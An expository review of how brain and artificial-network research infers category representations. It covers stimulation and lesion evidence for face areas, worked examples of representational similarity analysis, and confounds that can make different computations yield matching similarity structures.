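Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with epilepsy to locate the source of their seizures. Researchers can use these electrodes to change brain activity as well as record it. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and his colleagues stimulated two face-selective sites about a centimetre apart on one patient's right fusiform gyrus. During stimulation, real faces looked severely distorted to the patient, while the appearance of other objects changed little.

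Vinitha Rangarajan, Parvizi and others followed this in 2014 with a study of ten patients, five with electrodes in each hemisphere. They found face-selective responses on both sides. Stimulating the right fusiform gyrus changed how faces looked, but stimulating strongly face-selective sites on the left produced other visual effects, such as flashes of light. From recordings alone, the two sides would have seemed to have similar roles.

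Experiments on monkeys allow better control over which tissue is inactivated. Srivatsun Sadagopan and his colleagues (2017) used a drug to inactivate one face patch in macaques. The animals became worse at finding faces in natural scenes, but not at finding bodies or objects. Inactivating tissue outside the patch did not impair face detection. This is strong evidence that the patch is necessary for normal face detection in natural scenes.

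Sebastian Moeller and his colleagues (2017) reported that stimulating face patches strongly distorted monkeys' perception of faces. The stimulation did not affect their perception of many other objects, but it did affect their perception of some with a face-like shape, such as apples, and even some that did not activate the patch. Artificially adding activity to an area can therefore change perception of an object that the area does not normally help to represent.

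Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, tried to predict such effects. They used an artificial network with units laid out on a simulated sheet of cortex, and matched it to electrodes in the IT cortex of two macaques by comparing responses to 4,000 images. For each site, they generated series of seven images that changed gradually along the dimension the site was tuned to. The monkeys then chose which end of a series each image matched, with and without stimulation.

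The predicted and observed changes in the monkeys' choices correlated at 0.53. In a second experiment, in only one monkey, stimulation significantly shifted choices in the intended direction. These results support a causal role for IT activity in recognition. They do not support a causal role for any particular category, because the images were based on each site's tuning rather than on a distinction such as animal versus object.

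### Deficits after brain damage

Brain damage can show whether people need an area for a particular ability, but the results depend on which patients researchers study. Robotham, Rice and colleagues (2023) explain in *Systematic evaluation of high-level visual deficits and lesions* that most knowledge about how strokes affect high-level vision comes from single patients chosen for their unusual symptoms. Someone who can no longer recognise faces but reads normally is more likely to become a case study than someone with mild difficulties in both.

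Rice, Kerry and colleagues (2021), in *Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule*, studied 64 patients with damage to the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, in particular to see whether problems with faces and written words occur separately. Selective deficits were unusual. One ability can survive without the other, but those rare cases are a poor guide to what damage in the area usually does. As with face blindness after brain damage, some of the mixed deficits may have occurred because the lesions were larger than any one functional region.

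A 2025 dispute in the journal *Brain* concerned the same problem on a larger scale. Selma Lugtmeijer and colleagues tested 307 stroke patients on eight visual features, including colour, motion and texture, and interpreted the results as evidence against specialised modules. Colour and motion are not object categories, but neuroscientists often cite areas V4 and MT as the clearest examples of visual specialisation. In a letter, Griffis and Boes objected that a non-significant association is not evidence against modularity. They recommended testing V4 and MT directly instead of searching the whole brain.

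Lugtmeijer, de Haan and Scholte (2025), in *Reply*, answered that a true module should be necessary for its function, so damage to it should cause clear deficits. Only four of nine patients with MT damage had a motion deficit, and 84% of the 25 patients with a motion deficit had no MT damage. The strongest associations also lay outside the predicted areas. For motion, the peak was near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes. They argued that low statistical power could not explain this, since the same whole-brain method easily detected the link between V1 damage and partial loss of the visual field.

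Their counts also contain evidence that MT contributes to motion perception without being indispensable. Four of the nine patients with MT damage had motion deficits (44%), compared with 21 of the remaining 298 (about 7%, if all of them had usable motion scores). Chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time, although the patients with MT damage may simply have had larger strokes. Griffis and Boes are also right to worry about statistical power, because a whole-brain search is unlikely to detect the role of an area that was damaged in only nine patients.

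A stroke usually damages one hemisphere and can leave MT intact in the other, whereas the classic case of motion blindness, published in 1983, followed damage to both hemispheres. The stroke cohort is therefore good evidence that damage to MT doesn't always abolish motion perception, but weak evidence that all visual areas contribute equally.

### A code can be both distributed and specialised

Haxby's decoding results and the effects of local stimulation are compatible. Suppose ten brain areas respond differently to faces and other objects. The two average responses differ by 3 standard deviations of the noise in one area, and by only 0.8 in each of the other nine.

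If the noise is normally distributed and independent between areas, the best classifier is right 93% of the time using the first area and 66% using any one of the others. Combining the nine weaker areas gives a difference of 0.8 × √9 = 2.4 standard deviations and an accuracy of 88%. With all ten, accuracy is 97%.

If the brain recognised faces using only the strongest area, inactivating that area would reduce the person to guessing. But a researcher who left it out could still decode faces from the other nine areas with 88% accuracy, compared with 97% from all ten, and might wrongly conclude that the strongest area did not matter much.

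Recordings from inside the human brain show a similar mixture. *Intracerebral Electrophysiological Recordings to Understand the Neural Basis of Human Face Recognition* (Rossion, Jacques and Jonas, 2023) reviews experiments in which patients saw six pictures a second, and every fifth picture was a face. Faces therefore appeared 1.2 times a second, and activity that repeated at that rate had to reflect a difference between faces and the other pictures. In the first 28 patients, the researchers found this activity at 555 recording sites, or 23% of those in the grey matter of the ventral occipitotemporal cortex. It was strongest in the right lateral fusiform gyrus, close to the FFA. Electrodes can pick up signals from a few millimetres away, so 23% may be an overestimate, but fMRI maps may also omit weak responses because they show only voxels above a threshold.

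There is also a computational reason to expect some specialisation. Knowing how faces change in appearance as they turn helps a viewer recognise a new face from the side after seeing it once from the front, but experience with chairs helps little. *The Invariance Hypothesis Implies Domain-Specific Regions in Visual Cortex* (Leibo, Liao and colleagues, 2015) grouped objects by how similarly their images changed during rotation. Faces and bodies formed large clusters, while vehicles, chairs and animals split into many small ones. The brain might therefore have large face regions alongside specialised regions too small for fMRI to detect. This is a prediction from a simplified model, not evidence that the brain develops this way.

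### A probe that succeeds at every layer

If a linear probe identifies dogs with 95% accuracy at all 12 layers of an artificial network, the network doesn't necessarily recognise dogs separately at each layer, and some layers may contribute nothing to recognising them. Many networks add each layer's output to a copy of its input, so information that appears in one layer can remain available in all the later ones. The probe might also use different cues at different depths, such as grass in the early layers and head shape in the later ones.

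The objection about V1 and V2 largely doesn't apply to an artificial network, because researchers can train the probe on exactly the activation vector that the next layer receives. But the difference that the probe detects may still have no effect on the next layer. If that layer multiplies the vector by a matrix *W*, and dogs differ from other inputs only along a direction *v* for which *Wv* = 0, the multiplication removes the difference, even if the probe identifies dogs perfectly. Researchers can look for such cases by removing the direction from the activations at one layer at a time and measuring the effect on the network's answers.

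Another problem is that probes for both *dog* and *animal* can succeed, even at every layer, in a network that has no hierarchy. Such a network might have a separate direction for each of 20 kinds of object, including several animals, and no direction that the animals share. A linear probe can still identify animals perfectly by adding the animal directions together. It can identify an arbitrary group, such as dogs, spoons and lorries, just as well.

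A harder test would train the animal probe on dogs, cats and birds, then test it on horses. In the imagined network the probe would fail, because the horse direction has nothing in common with the others. If the probe succeeded in a real network, the representations of these animals would have to share something it could use, though this might be legs or fur rather than membership of the category *animal*.

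## The 92-image study of human and monkey cortex

Decoding starts from categories that researchers choose in advance. Haxby's group asked whether brain activity distinguished eight categories, so they could not have discovered that the brain groups objects in some other way. In *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) treated each of 92 pictures as a separate condition and looked at which ones evoked similar activity. They concluded that IT cortex in both species separates animate from inanimate objects, with faces and bodies as smaller clusters among the animate ones. This is a claim about hierarchy, which the research on the FFA and on decoding did not make.

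### From activation vectors to an RDM

The human data came from fMRI and the monkey data from electrodes, and no voxel in a person's brain corresponds to a particular neuron in a monkey's. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this problem by first comparing the responses to different pictures within each brain, then comparing those similarities between brains. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) describes the same difficulty in matching a computational model's units to neurons or voxels.

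Suppose that a brain region has only four voxels, which respond to four pictures as follows.

| Picture | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cat | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Chair | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Lamp | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Each row is an activation vector. Kriegeskorte and his colleagues measured the dissimilarity of two vectors as 1 − r, where r is the Pearson correlation across voxels or neurons. For the dog and the cat, subtracting each picture's mean response of 2.5 leaves (1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5) and (1.5, 0.5, −1.5, −0.5). Multiplying these voxel by voxel and adding the products gives 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 4. The squares in each vector add up to 5, so r = 4 / √(5 × 5) = 0.8, and the dissimilarity is 0.2. The same calculation for every pair gives the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM).

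| | Dog | Cat | Chair | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Cat | 0.2 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Chair | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Lamp | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The two halves of the table mirror each other, so it contains six separate values. A set of 92 pictures gives 4,186.

The choice of dissimilarity measure affects the result. If every voxel responded twice as strongly to the dog, its vector would be (8, 6, 4, 2). The correlation with the original vector would be 1, so the dissimilarity would be 0, although the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the two vectors is about 5.5. Correlation distance therefore ignores differences in overall response strength, which is what most research on the FFA measured.

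Another problem is that noise makes the measured vectors for two pictures differ even when the pictures evoke identical activity, so ordinary distances are too large on average. Researchers can correct this by measuring the difference between two pictures twice, in separate halves of the data, and multiplying the results. If a voxel's true difference is zero, the measured difference might be +0.3 in one half and −0.2 in the other. Squaring either number gives a positive value, but their product is −0.06, and such products average zero over many voxels. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) describes these cross-validated distances as now standard, along with Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances. Mahalanobis distances take account of the noise in each voxel and the noise that voxels share.

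### Comparing two RDMs

Suppose a monkey sees the same four pictures and its neurons give a different set of dissimilarities. The two sets may be on different scales, so the comparison uses the rank order of the dissimilarities within each set.

| Pair | Person | Rank | Monkey | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Chair and lamp | 0.6 | 2 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Cat and lamp | 1.0 | 3 | 0.8 | 2 |
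| Dog and lamp | 1.4 | 4 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Dog and chair | 1.6 | 5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Cat and chair | 1.8 | 6 | 1.2 | 5 |

The correlation between the two columns of ranks, known as Spearman's correlation, is 0.89. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend rank correlations because fMRI may distort the distances between neural patterns while preserving their order. They prefer a related measure, Kendall's tau-a, for testing models that predict many ties, such as one in which all animals are equally similar. In their simulation, two simplified category models had higher Spearman correlations than the true model.

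The six dissimilarities are not independent, because each picture contributes to three of them. An unusual response to the lamp, for example, would change all three of its values. An ordinary significance test assumes independence, so researchers instead shuffle the names of the pictures in one RDM, recalculate the correlation and repeat this many times. Four pictures allow only 24 orders. Here the correct order gives the highest correlation, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04, which is the lowest possible with four pictures. The toolbox by Nili and his colleagues requires at least 20 pictures for this test.

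A model can correlate significantly with the data and still match them poorly, and noise prevents even a perfect model from reaching 1. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the score that the true model would get with the data available. For its upper bound, Nili and colleagues correlate each person's RDM with the average of everyone's, including that person's own, which makes the agreement slightly too high. For the lower bound, they leave that person out of the average. If the bounds are 0.30 and 0.38, a model that scores 0.35 does as well as anyone could expect, while one that scores 0.20 fails to explain some of the real structure in the data. If the ceiling is low, researchers need better measurements before they can tell good models apart.

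### What the two species had in common

The 92 pictures were colour photographs of single objects on a grey background. They included human and animal faces and bodies, natural objects such as fruit and vegetables, and artificial objects.

Four people saw the pictures in a scanner while they watched for colour changes in a small cross at the centre of the screen. The researchers analysed 316 voxels in each person's IT cortex, using a separate part of the data to select those that responded most strongly to the pictures. The monkey data came from an earlier study led by Roozbeh Kiani, whose team recorded 674 IT neurons in two animals as they saw more than 1,000 pictures. For both species, the researchers analysed the response to each picture separately and did not select voxels or neurons by category preference.

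The human and monkey RDMs had a Pearson correlation of 0.49 (p < 0.0001 after 10,000 random relabellings). The data were noisy, which limited how high this correlation could be. In a later paper, Mur and colleagues reported that the RDMs of the four individual people correlated with one another at only 0.28 on average. Averaging across people removes some noise, which helps explain why the human and monkey RDMs matched more closely than those of individual people.

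The RDMs would correlate even if both species only separated animate from inanimate things and all other differences were noise. To check whether the agreement came entirely from such broad categories, the researchers calculated the correlation within each category.

| Pictures compared | Correlation between species |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.49 |
| Animate objects | 0.51 |
| Inanimate objects | 0.20 |
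| Humans (faces and bodies) | 0.66 |
| Other animals (faces and bodies) | 0.35 |
| Human faces | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Animal faces | 0.12 (not significant) |

Even among inanimate objects, pairs that were far apart in one species tended to be far apart in the other. Some of the variation within categories is therefore a real feature of IT that both species share. The two results for faces are inconclusive because each set contained only 12 pictures.

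### The animate–inanimate division

Kriegeskorte and colleagues measured the broadest division, between animate and inanimate images, by calculating a category-boundary effect. This is the average dissimilarity of pairs with one animate and one inanimate image, minus the average for pairs in which both images are animate or both are inanimate. In the four-picture example, the mixed pairs average 1.45 and the other two average 0.4, so the effect is 1.05. The study first converted the dissimilarities to percentiles, so its effects are in percentile points.

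In human IT the effect was 36 points. In early visual cortex it was 7, 5 or 2 points, depending on how many voxels the researchers included, and the 2-point effect was not significant. The animate–inanimate division in IT was therefore not simply a copy of one in early visual cortex. The RDMs for the two regions correlated at 0.38, so the regions did share some information, but it was mostly about differences other than animacy.

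The researchers also calculated RDMs from the pictures' colours, brightness and silhouettes, and from models of V1 and of intermediate features similar to those in V4 and posterior IT. None of these RDMs had the clusters they found in IT. This is good evidence against the particular models tested, but other visual differences between animate and inanimate objects could still explain the division.

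Later models came closer to matching human IT. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Deep convolutional neural net model explains IT object representational space* describes an image classifier whose layers became steadily more similar to human IT with depth. The classifier reached the noise ceiling after researchers reweighted its final layers to emphasise the same semantic dimensions as IT. A match at the ceiling means these data can't distinguish the model's distances from IT's, but very different computations can produce the same distances.

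A large category-boundary effect is also compatible with a smooth gradient of animacy, with no gap or step between the categories. For example, ten pictures could evoke responses spaced equally along a line from 1 to 10, with inanimate objects at 1 to 5 and animals at 6 to 10. Pairs within a category would then be 2 units apart on average, and pairs across categories would be 5 apart. In percentiles, the effect would be 40 points, slightly more than in IT, though the two numbers are not directly comparable because noise reduces the effect in real data.

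### What the cluster trees show

The study's best-known figures are probably its two cluster trees, one for each species. They come from hierarchical clustering, which in this study repeatedly merged the two groups with the smallest average dissimilarity between them. The height of each link in a tree is the dissimilarity at which the two groups merged. In the four-picture example, the dog and cat merge first, at 0.2, then the chair and lamp, at 0.6, and finally the two pairs, at 1.45.

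In both species, the top split of the tree separated most animate objects from most inanimate ones, and faces and body parts formed clusters on the animate side. Fruit and vegetables fell on the inanimate side, so the split was not between living and non-living things.

The method produces nested trees from any data, so the nesting here is not a finding. Kriegeskorte and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes some categorical structure exists. But it receives no category labels, so the match between the branches and the categories is informative. It would be very unlikely to sort 92 pictures this well by chance. The trees for early visual cortex are a useful control, since the same method and pictures did not produce these categories there.

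But branches can match categories well even when the pictures don't form separate clusters. With the ten evenly spaced pictures from earlier, if ties go to the pair nearest the start of the line, the method first joins neighbours (1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on) and finishes with pictures 1 to 4 on one branch and 5 to 10 on the other. Only one picture is on the wrong branch. A researcher who saw this tree might reasonably describe it as an animate–inanimate split with one exception, even though the gap between neighbouring pictures is the same all along the line.

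Link heights contain more information than the branching. Two tight, distant clusters would produce many low links and one very high one, whereas the heights in the ten-picture tree rise gradually, from 1 to 2, 3 and 5. Comparing the real tree with trees from simulated data that have a gradient but no clusters would show whether its highest links were unusual.

The correlation between species, the correlations within categories and the category-boundary effect all use the dissimilarities directly, so they don't depend on the trees. A linear classifier also separated animate from inanimate pictures using activity in IT, but apparently not in early visual cortex. These results support the top division and the finer differences within it, but they don't test whether faces and bodies belong together inside a larger animate group. A direct test would check whether pictures of bodies are reliably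 closer to pictures of faces than to pictures of inanimate objects.

### Comparison with people's judgments

Mur and colleagues tested whether any category hierarchy in IT cortex resembles the one that people use. They asked 16 people, none of whom had been in the scanner, to arrange 96 pictures on a computer screen so that similar objects were close together. Four of these pictures had been omitted from the comparison with monkeys. Participants first arranged all 96, then smaller groups that a program selected to clarify uncertain distances. This took about an hour, much less time than judging all 4,560 pairs one by one.

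The instructions did not mention categories, but 15 of the 16 people said they had arranged the objects by meaning. The average judgments had a Spearman correlation of 0.39 with human IT. Their correlation with the FFA alone was lower, at 0.22, and their correlation with early visual cortex was not significant.

Both the judgments and IT separated animate from inanimate objects and faces from bodies. However, the judgments separated humans from other animals, and natural from artificial objects, much more strongly than IT did. The overall RDMs for human and monkey IT were more similar to each other than either was to the RDM for the judgments.

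The differences matter for hierarchy because, below the top level, people grouped the pictures by kind of animal, as a taxonomy does, while the clusters in IT depended on whether a picture showed a face or a body. In IT, animal faces clustered with human faces, apart from animal bodies. In the judgments, the split between humans and other animals came above the split between faces and bodies, so animal faces were grouped with animal bodies.

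The judgments were also more categorical than IT. After adjusting the data so that the two measures were equally reliable, Mur and her colleagues found that four divisions (animate/inanimate, face/body, human/non-human and natural/artificial) accounted for 31% of the variation in individual people's judgments and 21% of the variation in IT. The remaining 79% in IT includes noise as well as real differences within categories, so it doesn't measure how continuous IT is.

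IT may supply some of the distinctions people use, with other brain areas adding the rest. But some of the difference between IT and the judgments may come from the tasks. Arranging pictures on a screen is slow and deliberate, and participants can use anything they know about the objects, whereas people in the scanner were attending to a coloured cross.

### A gap or a gradient?

Besides the trees, the study included two-dimensional plots that placed pictures close together if they evoked similar activity. Kriegeskorte and colleagues describe a clean separation between animate and inanimate objects in these plots, but add that the plots don't show whether the responses form clusters. The plots are also approximate, since their distances correlated with the original dissimilarities at 0.67 for monkeys and 0.78 for humans. Reducing the data to two dimensions could therefore have hidden a real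 gap or exaggerated a small one.

The mix of pictures affects how large any gap appears. About half of the 92 pictures showed animate things, and 24 of these were faces. Nine of the 12 animal bodies belonged to four-limbed animals, so few were insects, fish or other animals that people tend to see as less animate. Removing pictures 4 to 7 from the ten-picture example would create a wide gap through selection alone. Ritchie and his colleagues raised this problem about research on the FFA.

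Standard statistical tests do not solve this problem. The researchers resampled their pictures to estimate how the category-boundary effect would vary with other pictures from the same categories. But if the original set contains few intermediate cases, the resampled sets will rarely contain more.

*The Animacy Continuum in the Human Ventral Vision Pathway* reports an fMRI experiment that included such cases. Participants saw ten animal species, ranging from high to low animacy, and two inanimate categories. Brain activity for the most animate species differed most from activity for artificial objects, and activity for the least animate species differed least. The experiment found no evidence of two separate groups, and the paper suggests that earlier signs of a sharp division may have come from biased selections of stimuli. The experiment could have missed a gap, especially with only 12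 categories, but it is the right kind of test. In 2025, *Representational dynamics of the main dimensions of object space* cited several researchers who had suggested a continuum or hierarchy of animacy instead of a two-way split.

A different set of pictures can change even the main branches of the tree. Baldassi, Alemi-Neissi and colleagues (2013), in *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership*, recorded from 94 IT neurons in two monkeys while the monkeys viewed 213 greyscale pictures. Animate objects made up about 40% of each main branch. The branches differed in how much of the picture the object filled. Bulky objects made up more than 60% of one branch and about 20% of the other, and faces were grouped with other round things, including a cup and a ball.

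Baldassi and colleagues suggest that colour may partly explain the conflict with the earlier results, since skin and fur have similar hues. They also point to near-duplicate images. A dozen similar human faces are likely to cluster whether or not the neurons respond to the category. Their own set included many matched pairs, such as two hats, and far fewer categories had significant clusters when their statistical test kept each pair together.

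Their study has weaknesses too. It sampled fewer neurons from a smaller part of IT, and a linear classifier could still separate animate from inanimate objects in their data. Liu, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2013) used fMRI in monkeys and again found the animate–inanimate division in IT, with a cluster of faces inside it (*Intrinsic structure of visual exemplar and category representations in macaque brain*). The division therefore appears with more than one recording method, but it doesn't dominate every set of pictures.

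Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed that IT uses a code that combines categories with continuous variation inside each one. They noted that single IT neurons do not typically switch on for members of a category and off for everything else. The continuous part has good support, because differences within categories matched across species. The evidence for the categorical part shows that animacy and faces strongly affect the distances between responses to these pictures. It doesn't show that the responses fall into separate groups, and it can't show that IT represents a face as belonging to something animate, since an RDM contains only distances.

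## How different computations can produce matching similarity structures

An RDM contains only distances, so two systems can have similar RDMs while responding to different properties of the pictures. Systems that do the same task can also have dissimilar RDMs. Most demonstrations of these effects use artificial networks, because researchers can control what each network learns to compute. A match between a network's RDM and that of IT cortex can therefore look like evidence that both represent the same hierarchy of categories, even if they respond to different properties of the pictures.

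### Correlated features in the stimuli

Suppose the four pictures from the worked example of RSA each had a red dot on the bottom edge, 0 cm from the left for the cat, 1 cm for the dog, 6 cm for the lamp and 9 cm for the chair. A device that measures only the dot's position would place the cat and dog 1 cm apart, the lamp and chair 3 cm apart, and the cat and chair 9 cm apart. The Spearman correlation between all six of its distances and the person's RDM is 0.94, which is higher than the monkey's 0.89 even though the device detects nothing about the objects.

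In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call a property like the dot's position a second-order confound. Like an ordinary confound, such as grass behind the dogs, it predicts the category, but it also reproduces the pattern of distances between categories. For example, light bulbs resemble balloons in both shape and gloss, and differ from dogs in both. A system that detects only shape and one that detects only gloss could therefore have very similar RDMs for these objects.

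Their simplest demonstration uses points on a plane as stimuli. One system compares points by the straight-line distance between them, and the other by the angle between them as seen from the origin. In the first data set, the two groups of points are centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1). The centres are 9.9 units and about 76 degrees apart, so both systems separate the groups and their similarity structures correlate strongly. In the second data set, the centres are (1, 1) and (8, 8). They are still 9.9 units apart, but the angle between them is zero. The correlation is now low, although neither system has changed.

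The researchers then trained image classifiers on photographs from ten categories. One network learned from ordinary photographs, and others learned from copies in which the position of a single pixel indicated the category. These other networks classified photographs perfectly when the pixel was present and performed near chance without it. In one version, the researchers chose the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them correlated at more than 0.9 with the distances between categories in the ordinary network. On photographs with the pixel, this network's RDM matched the ordinary network's about as well as a second ordinary network's would. When the pixel positions did not follow those distances, the match was much weaker.

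The same approach worked with brain data. The researchers used macaque IT responses to 3,200 images to train a network to rely on a small white patch. Its RDM matched the macaque data as well as the RDM of a network trained on the unaltered images did.

Their last experiment used the 92 pictures from the comparison of humans and monkeys. This time they chose the pixel positions by hand from the category tree, without brain data. In one arrangement, they placed the pixel near the top for inanimate objects and near the bottom for animate ones, with humans on the left, other animals on the right, and separate positions for faces and bodies. The resulting networks correlated with human IT as strongly as a network trained on natural images, and significantly more strongly than networks trained with random pixel positions. A network can therefore match IT on these pictures without detecting anything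 about animals, faces or bodies, as long as what it detects varies with the category tree.

These experiments are strong evidence about what an RSA score can establish, but much weaker evidence that existing results are wrong. A confound that explained a published result would have to be present in the original pictures, but the researchers added the pixels only to the networks' pictures. The people and monkeys had seen the originals, and in the macaque experiment the patch-trained networks scored poorly on unaltered images. In both brain experiments, the researchers also judged matches against an ordinary network's score, not the noise ceiling, so the standard may not have been hard to reach. Dujmović and colleagues call mistaken inferences from RSA "not just possible but also probable", but their evidence better supports their concession that the findings can't show whether such confounds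 drive existing results.

Natural confounds are still plausible, because dogs resemble cats more than aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture as well as in category. Dujmović and colleagues recommend comparing systems on more varied sets of pictures and running experiments that manipulate the suspected confound. In the example with the red dot, swapping the dog's dot with the chair's would change the device's correlation with the person's RDM from 0.94 to −0.60, assuming the person's responses did not depend on the dot. Such experiments can test only the confounds a researcher has thought of, and photographs have too many properties to vary them all.

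### Easy features that dominate the distances

A network can compute two features equally well but represent one much more strongly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy task was to report one particular number in the list. The hard task was to report whether the sum of four other numbers was odd or even, which requires combining all four.

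The networks learned to do both tasks perfectly on new lists. However, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in activity in the layer just before the output, while the hard feature accounted for only about 5%.

To see how this affects RSA, suppose that a network represents two independent yes-or-no features. Inputs that differ only in the easy feature are 9 units apart in squared distance, and inputs that differ only in the hard feature are 1 unit apart. One input for each of the four combinations gives six pairs. The table compares this network with two others that each represent only one of the features.

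| Difference between the two inputs | Number of pairs | Network with both features | Network with only the easy feature | Network with only the hard feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard feature only | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Easy feature only | 2 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Both features | 2 | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The two-feature network has a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with the easy-feature network and −0.41 with the hard-feature network, although it computes the hard feature perfectly. If it represented both features equally strongly, both correlations would be 0.5.

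The trained networks produced the same kind of error. Networks that did both tasks looked very similar to those that did only the easy one and very different from those that did only the hard one. In some comparisons, two networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy tasks. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) had similarly found that networks trained on one task were more similar to untrained networks than to networks trained on a different task.

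Part of the explanation is that networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned first tend to take up more of the variance. Training a network on the hard feature before the easy one narrowed the gap. Networks can also represent a hard feature in several ways. For example, to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on, a network can compute "either, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods produce different intermediate activity, so two networks can solve the same problem but have different RDMs.

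The hard feature was important even though it accounted for a small share of the variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann calculated a concept vector for each feature, then added positive or negative multiples of it to the network's activity. They could reverse the network's answer about either feature for every input without changing its answers about the other. Reversing the answers about the hard feature took a smaller change in activity than reversing those about the other feature.

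Simple features don't always dominate a network's representations. In one experiment, networks classified colours, textures and shapes. Those with residual connections, which carry a layer's input forward past the layer, represented shape most strongly even though colour was easier to learn. Researchers therefore can't correct an RDM by assuming that it always exaggerates the easiest feature.

Two networks that both separate animate from inanimate objects strongly may have well-correlated RDMs even if only one of them distinguishes dogs from wolves. Calculating correlations within categories, as Kriegeskorte and his colleagues did for humans and monkeys, partly solves this problem by removing the hierarchy's top division from the comparison. But another strong feature, such as the difference between faces and bodies, could then dominate the distances among animate objects.

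The 2025 paper also questions the noise ceiling, which treats differences between individuals as noise. But two people could compute the same feature in ways that produce different activity, which would lower their agreement even with perfect measurements. A model could then reach the ceiling without computing that feature. In one of the paper's comparisons, networks trained on several easy tasks matched networks trained on several hard tasks better than the hard-task networks matched one another, even though the easy-task networks' representations did not solve the hard tasks.

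Lampinen and colleagues doubt that a new similarity measure will be enough, since many measures depend on variance in some way. Ignoring variance altogether would give too much weight to noise. Interventions provide stronger evidence, but researchers usually use the same biased analyses to choose what to intervene on. They recommend characterising a system's behaviour as completely as possible and looking for behaviours that the strongly represented features don't explain. For example, researchers could remove the animate–inanimate direction from a trained network and test whether the network still distinguishes dogs from wolves. Measuring the full range of behaviour and making such an intervention are both harder with a brain.

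### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Two networks can have matching similarity structures even if neither has learned anything, because similar pictures tend to produce similar activity in early layers whatever the weights are. Cui, Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), using RSA and centred kernel alignment (CKA), a closely related method that compares tables of similarities rather than dissimilarities.

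In one study, researchers made two random networks by adding large random numbers to every weight of a trained image classifier. On 20 photographs, the first layers of these networks had a CKA score of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. The original classifier and a version trained further on similar photographs scored only 0.95, although these two networks should have had much more in common.

The proposed correction is to calculate how similar the input pictures are to one another and subtract the part of each network's similarity table that this predicts:

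corrected similarity = K − αK₀

The correction replaces K with K − αK₀, where K is the similarity of two pictures in a network's layer, K₀ is their similarity as inputs, and α is the multiplier that makes the remaining values as small as possible overall. If α is 0.8 and two pictures have an input similarity of 0.5 and a layer similarity of 0.7, the correction subtracts 0.4 and leaves 0.3. After correction, the random networks' score fell to 0.43, while the related networks' score fell only to 0.72.

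In a larger test, Cui and his colleagues compared one trained network with 50 others trained on a different set of photographs, and counted how many pairs were significantly more similar than random networks. In the first of eight blocks of layers, ordinary RSA identified 18% or 88% of the pairs, depending on how the researchers had made the random networks, while corrected RSA identified all of them. By the fourth block, neither version identified any. Corrected CKA still identified every pair in the fourth block, but hardly any in later blocks.

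The failure in deep layers is hard to interpret. The two sets of photographs contained different classes, so the networks' later layers may really have differed. But the correction also assumes that input similarity contributes additively to similarity in every layer, which is less plausible after many stages of processing.

The correction can also remove real similarities. If two networks both detect fur, and furry animals also have similar pixels, subtracting pixel similarity will remove part of what the networks have in common. Nor can the correction remove a confound, such as shape, that the measure of input similarity doesn't capture. For the 92 pictures, simple similarities in colour, brightness or silhouette did not produce the clusters in IT.

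### Stimulus symmetries

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes the opposite error, in which two equally useful codes have different similarity structures. A symmetry here is a transformation that leaves the distribution of stimuli unchanged. For instance, if every direction of movement is equally common, rotating all the directions by the same angle leaves them equally common.

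Their simplest example has four neurons that respond to directions around a circle. Each neuron responds most strongly to one direction, and these preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. A neuron's response to any direction is the cosine of the angle between that direction and its preferred one, or zero if the angle is 90 degrees or more.

If the neurons prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, a stimulus at 0 degrees activates only the first neuron and a stimulus at 90 degrees activates only the second. Multiplying the two activation vectors neuron by neuron and adding the products gives a similarity of 0. If all four preferences are rotated by 45 degrees, each stimulus instead activates two neurons at about 0.71. The stimuli at 0 and 90 degrees have one of these neurons in common, so their similarity is 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5. Stimuli 180 degrees apart have none in common, so their similarity is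 still 0. The rotation therefore makes neighbouring directions more similar than opposite ones, whereas all four were equally dissimilar before.

Both codes contain the same information, and a later stage can recover any direction equally well from either by adjusting its weights. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that rotating the stimuli preserves the similarities only if it has the same effect as rotating or reflecting the whole set of activation vectors. These neurons' responses do not meet that condition. They also found the effect in networks trained on images. Continued training can also make a network's code drift, which changes its similarity table but leaves the code equally useful.

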